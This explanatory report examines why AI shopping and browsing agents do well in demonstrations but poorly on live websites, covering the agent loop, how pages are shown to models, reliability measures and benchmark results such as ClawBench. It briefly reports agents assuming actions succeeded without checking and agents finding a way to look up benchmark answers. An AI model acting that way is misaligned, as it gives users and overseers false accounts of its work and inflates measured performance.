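# Why AI agents that browse and shop for people work in demonstrations but fail in everyday use

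## How a computer-use agent operates a website

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as booking a table or buying a television, and the agent works through the website until it finishes or gives up. These agents do well in demonstrations and on several standard tests, but *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that they did much worse at completing orders, bookings and job applications on real public websites. Most explanations for the gap point to a problem at one point in the process, such as a vague request, a misread page or a missed click.

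A computer-use agent goes further than a chat assistant that recommends products, which searches, names a television or two, and leaves the buying to the person. Scripted automation also acts on the page, but a programmer has fixed every action in advance, and the script breaks when the shop moves a button. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a very crude script in a mock shop stocked with 1.18 million real Amazon products. The script pasted the whole request into the search box and bought the first result, which got 9.6% of purchases fully right. The distinction between agents and scripts is less clear now, because OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to control the browser. However, the model writes these programs during the task, in response to what is on the page. Structured checkout, in which an agent orders by exchanging defined data with the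 shop, skips the visible page.

This research goes back to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a platform where agents did web tasks with raw keyboard and mouse actions. It used saved copies of websites so that each task stayed the same between runs. In WebShop (2022), the best model completed 29% of purchases correctly, compared with 59% for expert human shoppers. WebArena (2023) broadened the range to 812 tasks on five sites that researchers host themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic gave developers a version of Claude that could control a desktop and browser, and in January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent descends quite directly from the 2017 work. One of its developers said the computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves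 its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. The biggest change is that OpenAI now starts with a large pretrained model and trains it further on tasks.

By late 2026, people can choose from several such agents. Anthropic says its extension, Claude in Chrome, reads, clicks and fills in forms on the page the person already has open. Its Claude Cowork desktop app includes a separate browser that by default gets nothing from the person's own browser, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. Perplexity's Comet (July 2025) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025) are whole browsers with an agent inside. Developers can build their own agents on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models or Google's Gemini 3.x. The agent program OpenClaw can run models from different companies.

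### The loop

The model in a computer-use agent takes in text and images and produces text. It has no direct connection to the browser. The harness, which is the program around the model, does everything else. It shows the model the page, carries out the model's actions and limits what it can do.

The four-part cycle that Google gives developers is typical. The harness sends the model the person's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model returns an action, such as a click at position (450, 120), with a short note of its purpose, such as clicking the search box. The harness converts that position to pixels, because Gemini gives coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid whatever the size of the window. In a window 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. A browser-control library such as Playwright performs the click. The harness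 then waits for the page to load and sends the model a new screenshot, and the model returns the next action. Each round is called a step, and the full record of the steps in one attempt is called a trajectory.

The cycle ends when the model's reply contains no further action, or when the harness reaches its limit on rounds. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* allows ten rounds by default, and OpenAI's allows twenty. A real harness can set a higher limit, but it needs one because a stuck agent could otherwise keep clicking indefinitely at the customer's expense.

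A step can include several actions. Claude often returns a short batch, such as clicking the search box, typing and requesting a new screenshot. The harness has to run these in order and stop at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click may go into the wrong field. If the model writes code, a single step can also contain loops and conditions. Batching reduces the number of calls to the model, but the model then takes several actions without seeing the page again. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to inspect a screenshot after every step. OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome in the application rather than rely on the model's final answer.

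Some agents also divide the work between models. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of computer use, distinguishes agents that run on one model from frameworks in which one model plans and another finds the right spot on the screen. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### What the model gets to look at

A harness can present a page as a picture, code, or a list of labelled elements called the accessibility tree, and each format omits some information about the page.

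Screenshots work on anything with a display, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans desktop, mobile and web programs, uses them alone for its main results. They preserve colour, layout and which window is on top. They leave out everything below the bottom edge of the window, so the agent may have to scroll and look again before it can click a button there, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. The model must also work out the position to click, which is hard when targets are small and crowded. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes tests from October 2025 in which Atlas repeatedly failed to pick the right day in a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, sometimes spending several minutes on it. Those tests are more than a year old, and Claude's tools now include a zoom for small text and controls, so the problem may well be smaller now.

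Page code (HTML) is the text from which the browser draws the page. It includes off-screen content and exact wording, but it is very long. Vardanyan shows a single form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than a hundred lines. On WorkArena, a test built on the workplace software ServiceNow, pages run from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Raw code also gives a poor idea of how the finished page looks, unless the harness adds layout information.

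The browser builds the accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The tree reduces each element to a role and a name, as in *button "Search" [ref_4]*, and the same weight field shrinks to two entries. The model can then output a click on ref_4, and the harness finds the element. This still works if an advertisement loads and pushes the button down the page. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* guide calls these references more reliable than coordinates for most web applications.

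The tree's usefulness depends on the labels that developers supply, though. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description in a 2024 collection of Android app screens had none. Among input controls such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was 73%. These screens come from phone apps rather than websites, and some of the unlabelled images may be decorative. Still, Vardanyan reports the same fault in well-known web form builders, where unlabelled buttons open the date pickers and menus. The tree can also miss content that a page draws as a single image, as many maps and design tools do, and it may not show that a pop-up is covering a button.

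How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on the same 330 WorkArena tasks, once with the tree (about 6,700 tokens per step) and once with page code (about 57,000). With the code, GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 55.8% to 73.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, in part because it began referring to elements that did not exist. The code in this experiment included data on which elements overlap, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that were blocked by another element. The two stronger models improved mostly at filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, and hardly changed at ordering from a catalogue, the task closest to shopping. The experiment does not rank all three views, because it tested screenshots only as a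 supplement to the tree, which raised scores by a few points.

Many harnesses now combine these ways of reading a page. The tool described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* guide offers the tree, the page text and screenshots, and Claude switches between them, using coordinates where the tree has no useful entry. Vardanyan, who runs a browser-agent company, argues that such design decisions determine success and that the model's ability is no longer the limit. The WorkArena result supports the first claim, since a different view of the page changed the same model's score by 17 points. The second claim looks wrong, because when Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same OpenClaw harness, success on live sites ranged from 3.3% to 33.3%.

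### Buying a television

Suppose someone types, "Buy me a 55-inch television for under $600, delivered by Friday." The agent first decides where to shop, then what to type into the search box. "55 inch TV" will probably work. It is better for the agent to use filters for the price and delivery date, or to check them later.

The results page lists perhaps several dozen sets, some of them advertisements. The agent has to decide whether to filter by size and price, how to sort the list, which sets to open, and when it has compared enough of them. If it opens four, it must retain the details of the earlier ones through every later step.

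On a product page, the agent has to find out whether the television is new or refurbished, who is selling it, and whether it can be delivered to the user's address by Friday. Some of this information may be behind a "details" link. One page often sells the same model in 43, 55 and 65 inches at different prices, and the size selected when the page opens may be the wrong one. If the agent changes the size, it needs to check the price again.

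The agent must check that the basket contains one television and no extended warranty or wall-mounting service. It must also read the total. If the television costs $589 and delivery adds $30, the order comes to $619, and the agent cannot tell from the request whether that is acceptable. It can ask the user, look for another television, or go ahead.

Up to this point, a mistake only wastes time. If the person had only wanted a link to a suitable set, the task would have been read-only, meaning that the agent looks something up and changes nothing on the site. Placing an order makes the task state-changing. At checkout the agent starts to handle an account login, a home address, a delivery slot and a card, and mistakes with these are harder to undo.

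A person may also step in at this point. OpenAI tells developers how much human involvement each kind of action needs. The agent can log in to a shop if the person's original request clearly allowed it. Typing an address or card number into a form counts as sending it to someone else, so the agent must ask first unless the person has already approved that specific use. It must always ask at the moment of payment and before solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle sites use to tell people from programs. The person must do a few things themselves, including getting past a browser's security warning and completing the last step of a password change. Google's system likewise marks each action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked, and Google advises against using the tool for actions where a serious error could not be corrected.

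The harness is responsible for enforcing such rules. Anthropic tells developers to check each action before it runs, because one batch of actions can take an agent through several stages of a checkout. OpenAI wants the agent to ask for approval only after it has done all the safe work, just before the risky click. This interrupts the person less often, but they must approve the result of many decisions they did not watch, based on a short message. If the message leaves out a television's size, they will not notice that the agent chose the wrong size.

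Once the person approves, the agent clicks "Place order". The browser sends the shop's server one request containing the product, the address and the payment details, and the shop fills the order using those values. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with a browser extension that lets an agent work through a real shop's checkout, then records the final request and blocks it before it reaches the server.

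In a real purchase, the browser sends the order and the page changes again. It may show an order number, a notice that the card was declined or the television has sold out, or nothing for several seconds. The agent has to read this page correctly too. If it mistakes a slow page for a failed one and clicks again, it may order a second television.

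## What it means to work: a demonstration, a test score and a dependable service

People can mean different things when they say an agent works. A demonstration shows that at least one attempt at a chosen task succeeded. A test score is an average over a fixed set of tasks. A service has to succeed nearly every time on the tasks its users bring, and its errors must be ones they can tolerate.

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a given task. A demonstration shows only that p is above zero for one task. A test score estimates the average of p over the tasks in the test. A dependable service needs a high p on nearly every task people commonly ask for, and the test may include few of those tasks.

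People filming a demonstration can also repeat the task until the agent succeeds. An agent that buys the right television 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The film of that success would be genuine, but about seven in ten customer orders would still fail.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-wrote *World of Bits* and later led Tesla's self-driving work, contrasted demonstrations with products in a June 2025 talk. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, quotes his slide, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the programming language Python, *any* is true if at least one item in a list is true, and *all* is true only if every item is. No real service works every time, so "nearly every time" is a fairer standard. The contrast came from Karpathy's experience with cars. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he described a 30-minute ride through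 Palo Alto in 2013 in which the car drove perfectly, with no human intervention. Twelve years later, driverless cars still relied on a good deal of remote human help.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called the work of turning a demonstration into a dependable service a "march of nines". By his estimate, raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. This is an engineer's rule of thumb from work on self-driving cars, and nobody has shown that it holds for shopping agents.

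### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.8 chance of completing a task on each of five independent attempts (p = 0.8, k = 5), the chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@5) is 0.9997, but the chance that it succeeds all five times (pass^5) is only 0.328.

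Pass@k comes from tests of code writing, where a program can generate five answers, run them, and keep one that works. Shopping doesn't allow this, since a shopper cannot order five televisions to get the right one. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests, introduced pass^k for such tasks. It measures how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts. In the test's shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026).

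To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes s, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failures. That share is C(s, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If an agent succeeds 8 times out of 10, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no failures, which gives 22%. Raising 8/10 to the fifth power would give 33%, but this method gives too high an estimate on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k).

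*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that the simple formulas also work only if the attempts are independent. If a shop's website is down all afternoon, five attempts made that afternoon will all fail.

An average also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is still 80%, but its average pass^5 is (1 + 0.6^5) / 2, or 0.54, compared with 0.33 for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. The first agent is much easier to use day to day, provided its user knows which tasks it always completes.

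Real computer-use agents are uneven in this way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents repeatedly on OSWorld. One agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times, so it solved about 42% only some of the time. The paper also tested three agents three times each. The last column below shows what pass^3 would have been if every task had been equally hard for the agent.

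| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | All three succeeded | All three, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The agents repeated their successes far more often than you would expect from their average scores, because their failures clustered on certain tasks. A pass^k figure calculated from an average is therefore suspect. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on TaxBench, a test of tax work, with a pass^5 of about 29%. Since 0.78^5 is also about 0.29, either the tax tasks were all about equally hard or the pass^5 figure was calculated from the average rather than measured.

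Randomness in how models choose their words does not fully explain this inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues largely switched it off for three smaller open models, and all three still failed on repeats of tasks they had solved. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model.

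Most published scores measure little of this. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 24 tasks were passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of those were passed every time. A test that ran each task once could have counted any of the other 12 as a success.

Inconsistency is only part of the problem, because an agent that performs consistently on a test can still fail consistently on the tasks users give it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean versions of tasks with versions that had hazards added. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks on a single attempt, but it solved only 44% of the hazardous ones in at least one of four attempts. For all 13 models that made four attempts, more of the loss came from tasks they could no longer solve at all than from tasks they now solved only sometimes.

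### Nearly right orders

The scores also depend on what counts as success. Under strict completion, a task counts as a success only if every required part is right. A partial score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfied, averaged across tasks.

The television order from the previous section might have five checkpoints: the size, the price, the condition, the delivery date, and a basket with nothing extra in it. If an agent places ten orders and gets four of the five right each time, its partial score is 80% and its strict completion is zero. If it places eight perfect orders and gets everything wrong on the other two, both figures are 80%. A customer can learn little from a partial score beyond the highest possible rate of strict completion.

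Partial scores still help developers see whether an agent is improving. They can also suit read-only tasks, since a person who asked for five hotels and got four good ones can use those four. Partial success is less useful when a task changes something, as a purchase does. An agent that buys a television in the wrong size has failed, even if the price and delivery date are right. For this reason, *τ-bench* passes an agent only if the customer database ends up exactly as it should. OSWorld allows scores between 0 and 1, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues converted them to pass or fail before measuring reliability.

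### When delegation pays

No single success rate separates a useful agent from a useless one. It depends on what the person gains from a success and loses from an error. Let V be the value of a success, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of running the agent and checking its work. Handing over the task pays on average if:

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0

Solving for p gives p > (L + c) / (V + L). If a success saves the person $10 of time, an error costs $40, and running the agent and checking its work cost $2, p must exceed 42/50, or 0.84. An agent with an 80% success rate would lose its user an average of $2 per task.

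The loss from an error makes the most difference. The figures below are illustrative, and keep V at $10 and c at $2.

| Task | Loss from an error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering soap | $5 | 47% |
| Buying a television that can go back | $40 | 84% |
| Booking a non-refundable flight | $400 | 98% |

The wrong soap is only a nuisance, so an agent that orders the right one half the time could be worth having. But one bad flight booking wipes out the gains from about fifty good ones. The cost of running and checking the agent matters more for small errands. If ordering soap by hand takes a minute that the person values at $1, and checking the agent's order costs $2, the agent isn't worth using even if it always orders the right soap.

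A person can lower the success rate an agent needs by checking its work before it pays. Suppose checking a flight booking adds $3 to the cost but catches every mistake, so an error wastes only $5 of time. The required success rate then falls from 98% to 67%. Agents that stop for approval can therefore be useful long before they are fit to act alone, provided the approval message is complete.

The uneven agent from earlier always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. With a $40 loss, delegating everything to it costs the user $2 per task on average, the same as with an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Delegating only the dependable half earns $8 per task, but the user has to know in advance which tasks those are.

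### What the Princeton researchers measured

Whether people can know this is one of the questions behind a research project at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Engineers there define reliability as the chance that a system does its job without failure for a set period under set conditions. That definition is hard to apply to an agent that may meet any web page or request, so the researchers split reliability into four properties that they could measure:

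- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes, or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher on the tasks it gets right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm that does.

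The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. For the second, they used 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 that had flawed answers or instructions. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

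Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose much less. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists agents with accuracies from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Its latest update adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. These models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones and slightly more reliable on *τ-bench*. On GAIA, the more open-ended test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

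The update also corrected the formula for consistent outcomes, which had given zero to any task with mixed results, so that an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. The new formula is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, so four successes in five now score 0.36. Scores for consistent outcomes now run from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also found that agents could look up some of GAIA's answers, and closed three ways of doing so.

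The headline comparison needs some care because the researchers designed their measures so that greater accuracy would not raise them automatically, which partly explains their slower rise. Under the new formula, an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. If it improves to solving a task half the time, its accuracy rises by 50 percentage points and its consistency falls from 1 to 0. The overall score also leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately so that good averages do not hide rare disasters.

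The separate measurements are a better guide to whether someone could hand over their shopping. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers only reworded a request. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in the airline tasks. Recent models had become better at estimating their overall success rate, but were often poor at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. For a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the tracker's agents had been more confident in the success between 54% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their confidence is therefore too unreliable for a user to decide which tasks to delegate.

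Neither test required an agent to operate a real shop's pages by sight, and the newest model in the tracker predates the GPT-6 models now on sale. The finding is good evidence that accuracy can rise without much gain in reliability, but it is weaker evidence about how dependable today's shopping agents are.

A very accurate agent might make the distinction unimportant, since an agent that never fails is also consistent and predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, their blog post on the research, but argue that agents acting alone where the stakes are high would need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% for this to apply. With the V and c used above, 99.9% is the break-even point when an error costs about $8,000. That standard is sensible for an industrial plant, one of their examples, but far too strict for groceries.

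### The comparison with human assistants

It would be odd to reject an agent for not being perfect, since human assistants and people who do their own shopping make mistakes too. Even WebShop's expert shoppers often failed to get a purchase fully right. On GAIA, people typically score above 90%, but well short of 100%.

The break-even calculation can take this into account. Suppose a person who books their own flights makes a $400 mistake 2% of the time. Delegating the booking also removes that risk, so the agent needs a success rate of (0.98L + c) / (V + L), or 96.1% instead of 98.0%. The agent could make mistakes almost twice as often as the person and still be worth using, because it saves them time. The objection is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but an agent still needs a high success rate for expensive purchases.

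In some jobs the human standard is very high. Patel said human drivers average one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about one every seven years.

People's mistakes are also easier to manage. Rabanser and colleagues describe a reliable coworker as one who gets the same job right from one day to the next, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can mostly fix. An assistant who is unsure whether $619 is too much for the television can avoid a possible mistake by calling to ask. Two assistants with the same error rate can still differ greatly in value if one misfiles documents and the other deletes them.

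Agents have been poor at identifying which of their results are doubtful. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested five coding agents, built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and asked them after each task how confident they were. They succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. None did better than random guessing at telling its correct results from its incorrect ones. Someone who relied on such an agent for costly work would have to check every result and count that time in c.

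## Measured success rates, from test computers to live websites

Computer-use agents score highest on office tasks on test computers and on short look-up tasks on public websites. They score much lower on long jobs that span several sites and on tasks that end in an order, a booking or a submitted form. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic. They also differ in the models tested, who ran them and how strict the grading was, so realism is only one possible reason for the falling scores.

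### Office work on a test computer

OSWorld-Verified, released in July 2025, is a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. It has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop computer, such as changing the line spacing in a document, joining two data files or finding something on a website. A program checks each result. The OSWorld team runs the listed agents itself under the same settings, which makes these scores easier to compare than most.

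Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks in August 2026, according to *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), where Yutori, a web-agent company, republishes the benchmark team's records. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which could also run code, had reached 90.2% in July. Both figures come from single runs. In November, *Browser Agent Leaderboards* ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first on OSWorld with 86.1%. Its publisher, Steel.dev, sells browser services for agents and compiles scores that developers and researchers have published elsewhere.

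The best agents now score above the usual human baseline of about 72%, but that estimate dates from the original 2024 study, and people might well score higher on the corrected version of the test. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes more than 300 problems that the team has dealt with since then, some of which would have lowered a competent person's score. For example, one task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the score depended on whether the blank line between them was double-spaced too.

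Some of the repairs also made the test less like everyday browsing. Shopping sites had blocked agents as robots, and the car-hire company Budget had added a CAPTCHA. The team sent some traffic through other internet addresses and replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek, which was easier to reach. These changes make sense for comparing models, because a blocked page is little evidence of a model's skill, but a customer who wanted a ticket from SeatGeek would still not have got one.

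The tasks are also fairly short. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer set of long desktop tasks, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% in July 2026, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*.

*MyPCBench* (2026) comes closer to the work of a personal assistant. It uses a test computer filled with the files, history and accounts of one invented person, Michael Scott, who is already logged in to 17 web apps that imitate real consumer products. Its 184 tasks draw partly on what people in the OpenClaw online community ask their agents to do. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the tasks perfectly in July 2026, a score that Yutori marks as self-reported.

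An agent in MyPCBench has to find out a lot about its user, but it doesn't have to log in or get past a site's defences. It also works for only one user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) points out that MyPCBench never sets the same task for different people. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent would pick a different television for someone with a smaller living room.

### Looking things up on live websites

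WebVoyager, introduced in 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Coursera. Most tasks require the agent to find something. Its designers' own agent scored 57%, and OpenAI later reported 87% for Operator. Steel.dev now lists 99.19% for an agent built on Claude Fable 5. No whole number of successes out of 643 gives 99.19%, so the developer probably left out some tasks or averaged several runs.

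In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) checked all 643 tasks and how developers had used them, and found that leaving out tasks is common. The company Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Browser Use also had people recheck only the runs that its automatic grader had not passed, so the corrections could raise its score of 89% but not lower it.

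The tasks also had flaws. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, and developers replaced them in different ways. The choice of date affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it. About 15% of tasks hardly needed a browser, such as finding the men's 100-metre record, which a model could probably give without looking it up. One task was to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, but the graders only expected the agent to find one.

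Akkil and colleagues wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. They named the site the agent had to use, set dates relative to the day of the test and replaced many easy tasks. Two people judged each result. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The new tasks were harder, so exaggeration doesn't account for all of the 18-point drop from OpenAI's figure. The rules also let a person solve CAPTCHAs, so Operator might have scored lower on its own.

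Before that re-test, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), by Tianci Xue and colleagues, argued that web agents had improved less than the published scores suggested. Grading was part of the problem. According to Akkil and colleagues, Xue's team found that automatic graders for WebVoyager disagreed with people on 20 to 40% of results.

Xue's team built a new test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Princeton researchers added it to their Holistic Agent Leaderboard in September 2025 and ran nine models. The best of the 22 results in the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* table is 42.3%, for GPT-5. Some of these runs used Browser Use's harness, which had scored 89% on WebVoyager. The tasks and models were different, but the comparison suggests that the earlier scores were a poor guide to performance on other websites.

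Less than a year later, agents had almost solved the same test. Yutori reports that an agent from the company Hark reached 97.7% by August 2026 in the part of the ranking where people judge the results. Steel.dev lists 97.0% for Browser Use's newer cloud agent and 93.0% for GPT-5.4. These scores deserve to be taken seriously, since several companies have passed 90% and Princeton's runs used models from 2025.

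The 2026 scores are good evidence that an agent can navigate an unfamiliar site, but Zhang and colleagues class both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web as read-only tests. Easy tasks in Online-Mind2Web take up to five steps, and a task counts as hard at eleven. An agent that scores 97% could be very good at finding a 55-inch television under $600 and still fail to buy it.

### Longer jobs across several sites

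In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the live websites but made the tasks much longer. They paid 248 people in the United States and Britain to label parts of their own browsing history, then joined related parts into larger tasks. They added some tasks they wrote themselves and some drafted by GPT-5.4, for a total of 200. One of the easier tasks asks for a Brussels sprouts recipe, a check on whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and a video about installing a dishwasher part. One of the hardest is planning a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, a place to stay and local food at each stop.

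A judge model marked each run against a list of about six requirements. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 met all of them on 44.5% of tasks, with a partial score of 68.9%. GPT-5.4 met them all on 33.5%, with a partial score of 55.4%. Opus 4.6 tended either to finish a task completely or to get several parts of it wrong. If it had missed requirements at random, it would have met all six on only about a tenth of tasks.

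Odysseys is easier than everyday use in some ways. Its instructions average 272 words and often name the sites, price limits and filters to use, so the agent has much less to guess than it would with a one-line request. The researchers also screened out browsing that required a login. A few tasks have the agent put items in a basket, but it doesn't have to pay.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported far lower scores in *CAP*. Their test has 420 tasks on 108 live sites, and they ran agents on 198 of the tasks. One example task is to compare laptops at Best Buy, check stock at Amazon and Target, look for recurring complaints in the reviews and watch video reviews on YouTube. On average, a task requires seven awkward operations, such as dragging a map, and four visual readings, such as following a chart. The agent passes only if it gets every operation and reading right and presents the answer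 as the task requires.

Manus had the highest strict success rate, at 8.0%. Perplexity's Comet finished 6.0% of tasks but had the highest partial score, at 48.0%. The researchers ran the commercial agents in November and December 2025, so current versions may do better.

The 8.0% doesn't prove that agents are useless, because people hardly did better. Twelve computer science graduate students, with an hour per task, finished 10.0% of them and had a partial score of 35.0%. Given the margins of error, 8.0% and 10.0% are practically the same result, so an agent that fails this test may be no worse than the person it works for. Xu and colleagues say the students usually failed because they forgot one requirement in a long list.

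CAP is more useful for finding which tasks agents do badly. Agents scored only 0.11 out of 1 on choosing date ranges, and zero on reading exact values from charts and tables. A wrong date range could easily spoil a hotel booking. But Xu and colleagues left out purchases, and they removed 31 of 139 candidate sites because the sites blocked automated access or required a login. CAP therefore cannot measure how often purchases, blocks or logins stop an agent.

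### ClawBench: ordering, booking and applying

ClawBench, first published in April 2026, covers much of what the other tests leave out. It has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, each ending in a purchase, a booking, a job application or another change. One task is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats for home delivery, with the note "no peanuts". The agent gets an invented customer's personal details, a throwaway email account and 30 minutes.

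Before the test, a person completes each task and marks the final request that the test's browser extension should block. The agent still meets the real website's pop-ups, login pages and bot checks. A judge model then compares the agent's run with the person's. For the Pad Thai order, it checks that the agent reached the last step with one dish in the basket, the right address and the note about peanuts.

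Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the OpenClaw harness. The last column below shows the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | $23 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | $4 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | $3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | $8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | $9 |
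| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | $29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | $3 |

All eight models failed 68 of the tasks, and there was no task that all eight solved. A person had completed every task beforehand, usually in about four and a half minutes. The researchers had already removed tasks that were unavailable or needed a phone code or government ID, so this isn't a human success rate of 100%.

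Success varied a lot by type of task. Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks, but only 2 of 13 travel tasks and none of the 8 job applications. These groups are small, but the model was probably better at shopping and worse at booking trips than its overall success rate of 33.3% suggests.

A pass also doesn't always mean that a valid order was ready to submit. The judge passed about 215 of the 1,224 runs, but only 111 runs triggered the block on the final request. For some tasks, including the Pad Thai order, the software has no web address to match, so the judge relies on the recording. The rules also allow a pass when something stops the agent at an accepted end point after it has completed all the earlier steps.

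### How the ClawBench runs failed

In runs that started properly, Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls, such as clicks and page loads, when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that agents fail because they don't try enough. Many agents were retrying a blocked page or sending the same form again. Across all runs, however, Sonnet's failures typically took less time than its successes (540 seconds, compared with 698), so a good number must have ended early.

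The other models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up on 85 of its 153 runs, and its median run had only four tool calls, so its 6.5% score reflects how readily it quit in this harness more than how well it handles a checkout. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle on 131 runs. GLM-5 kept going but ran out of time on 69.

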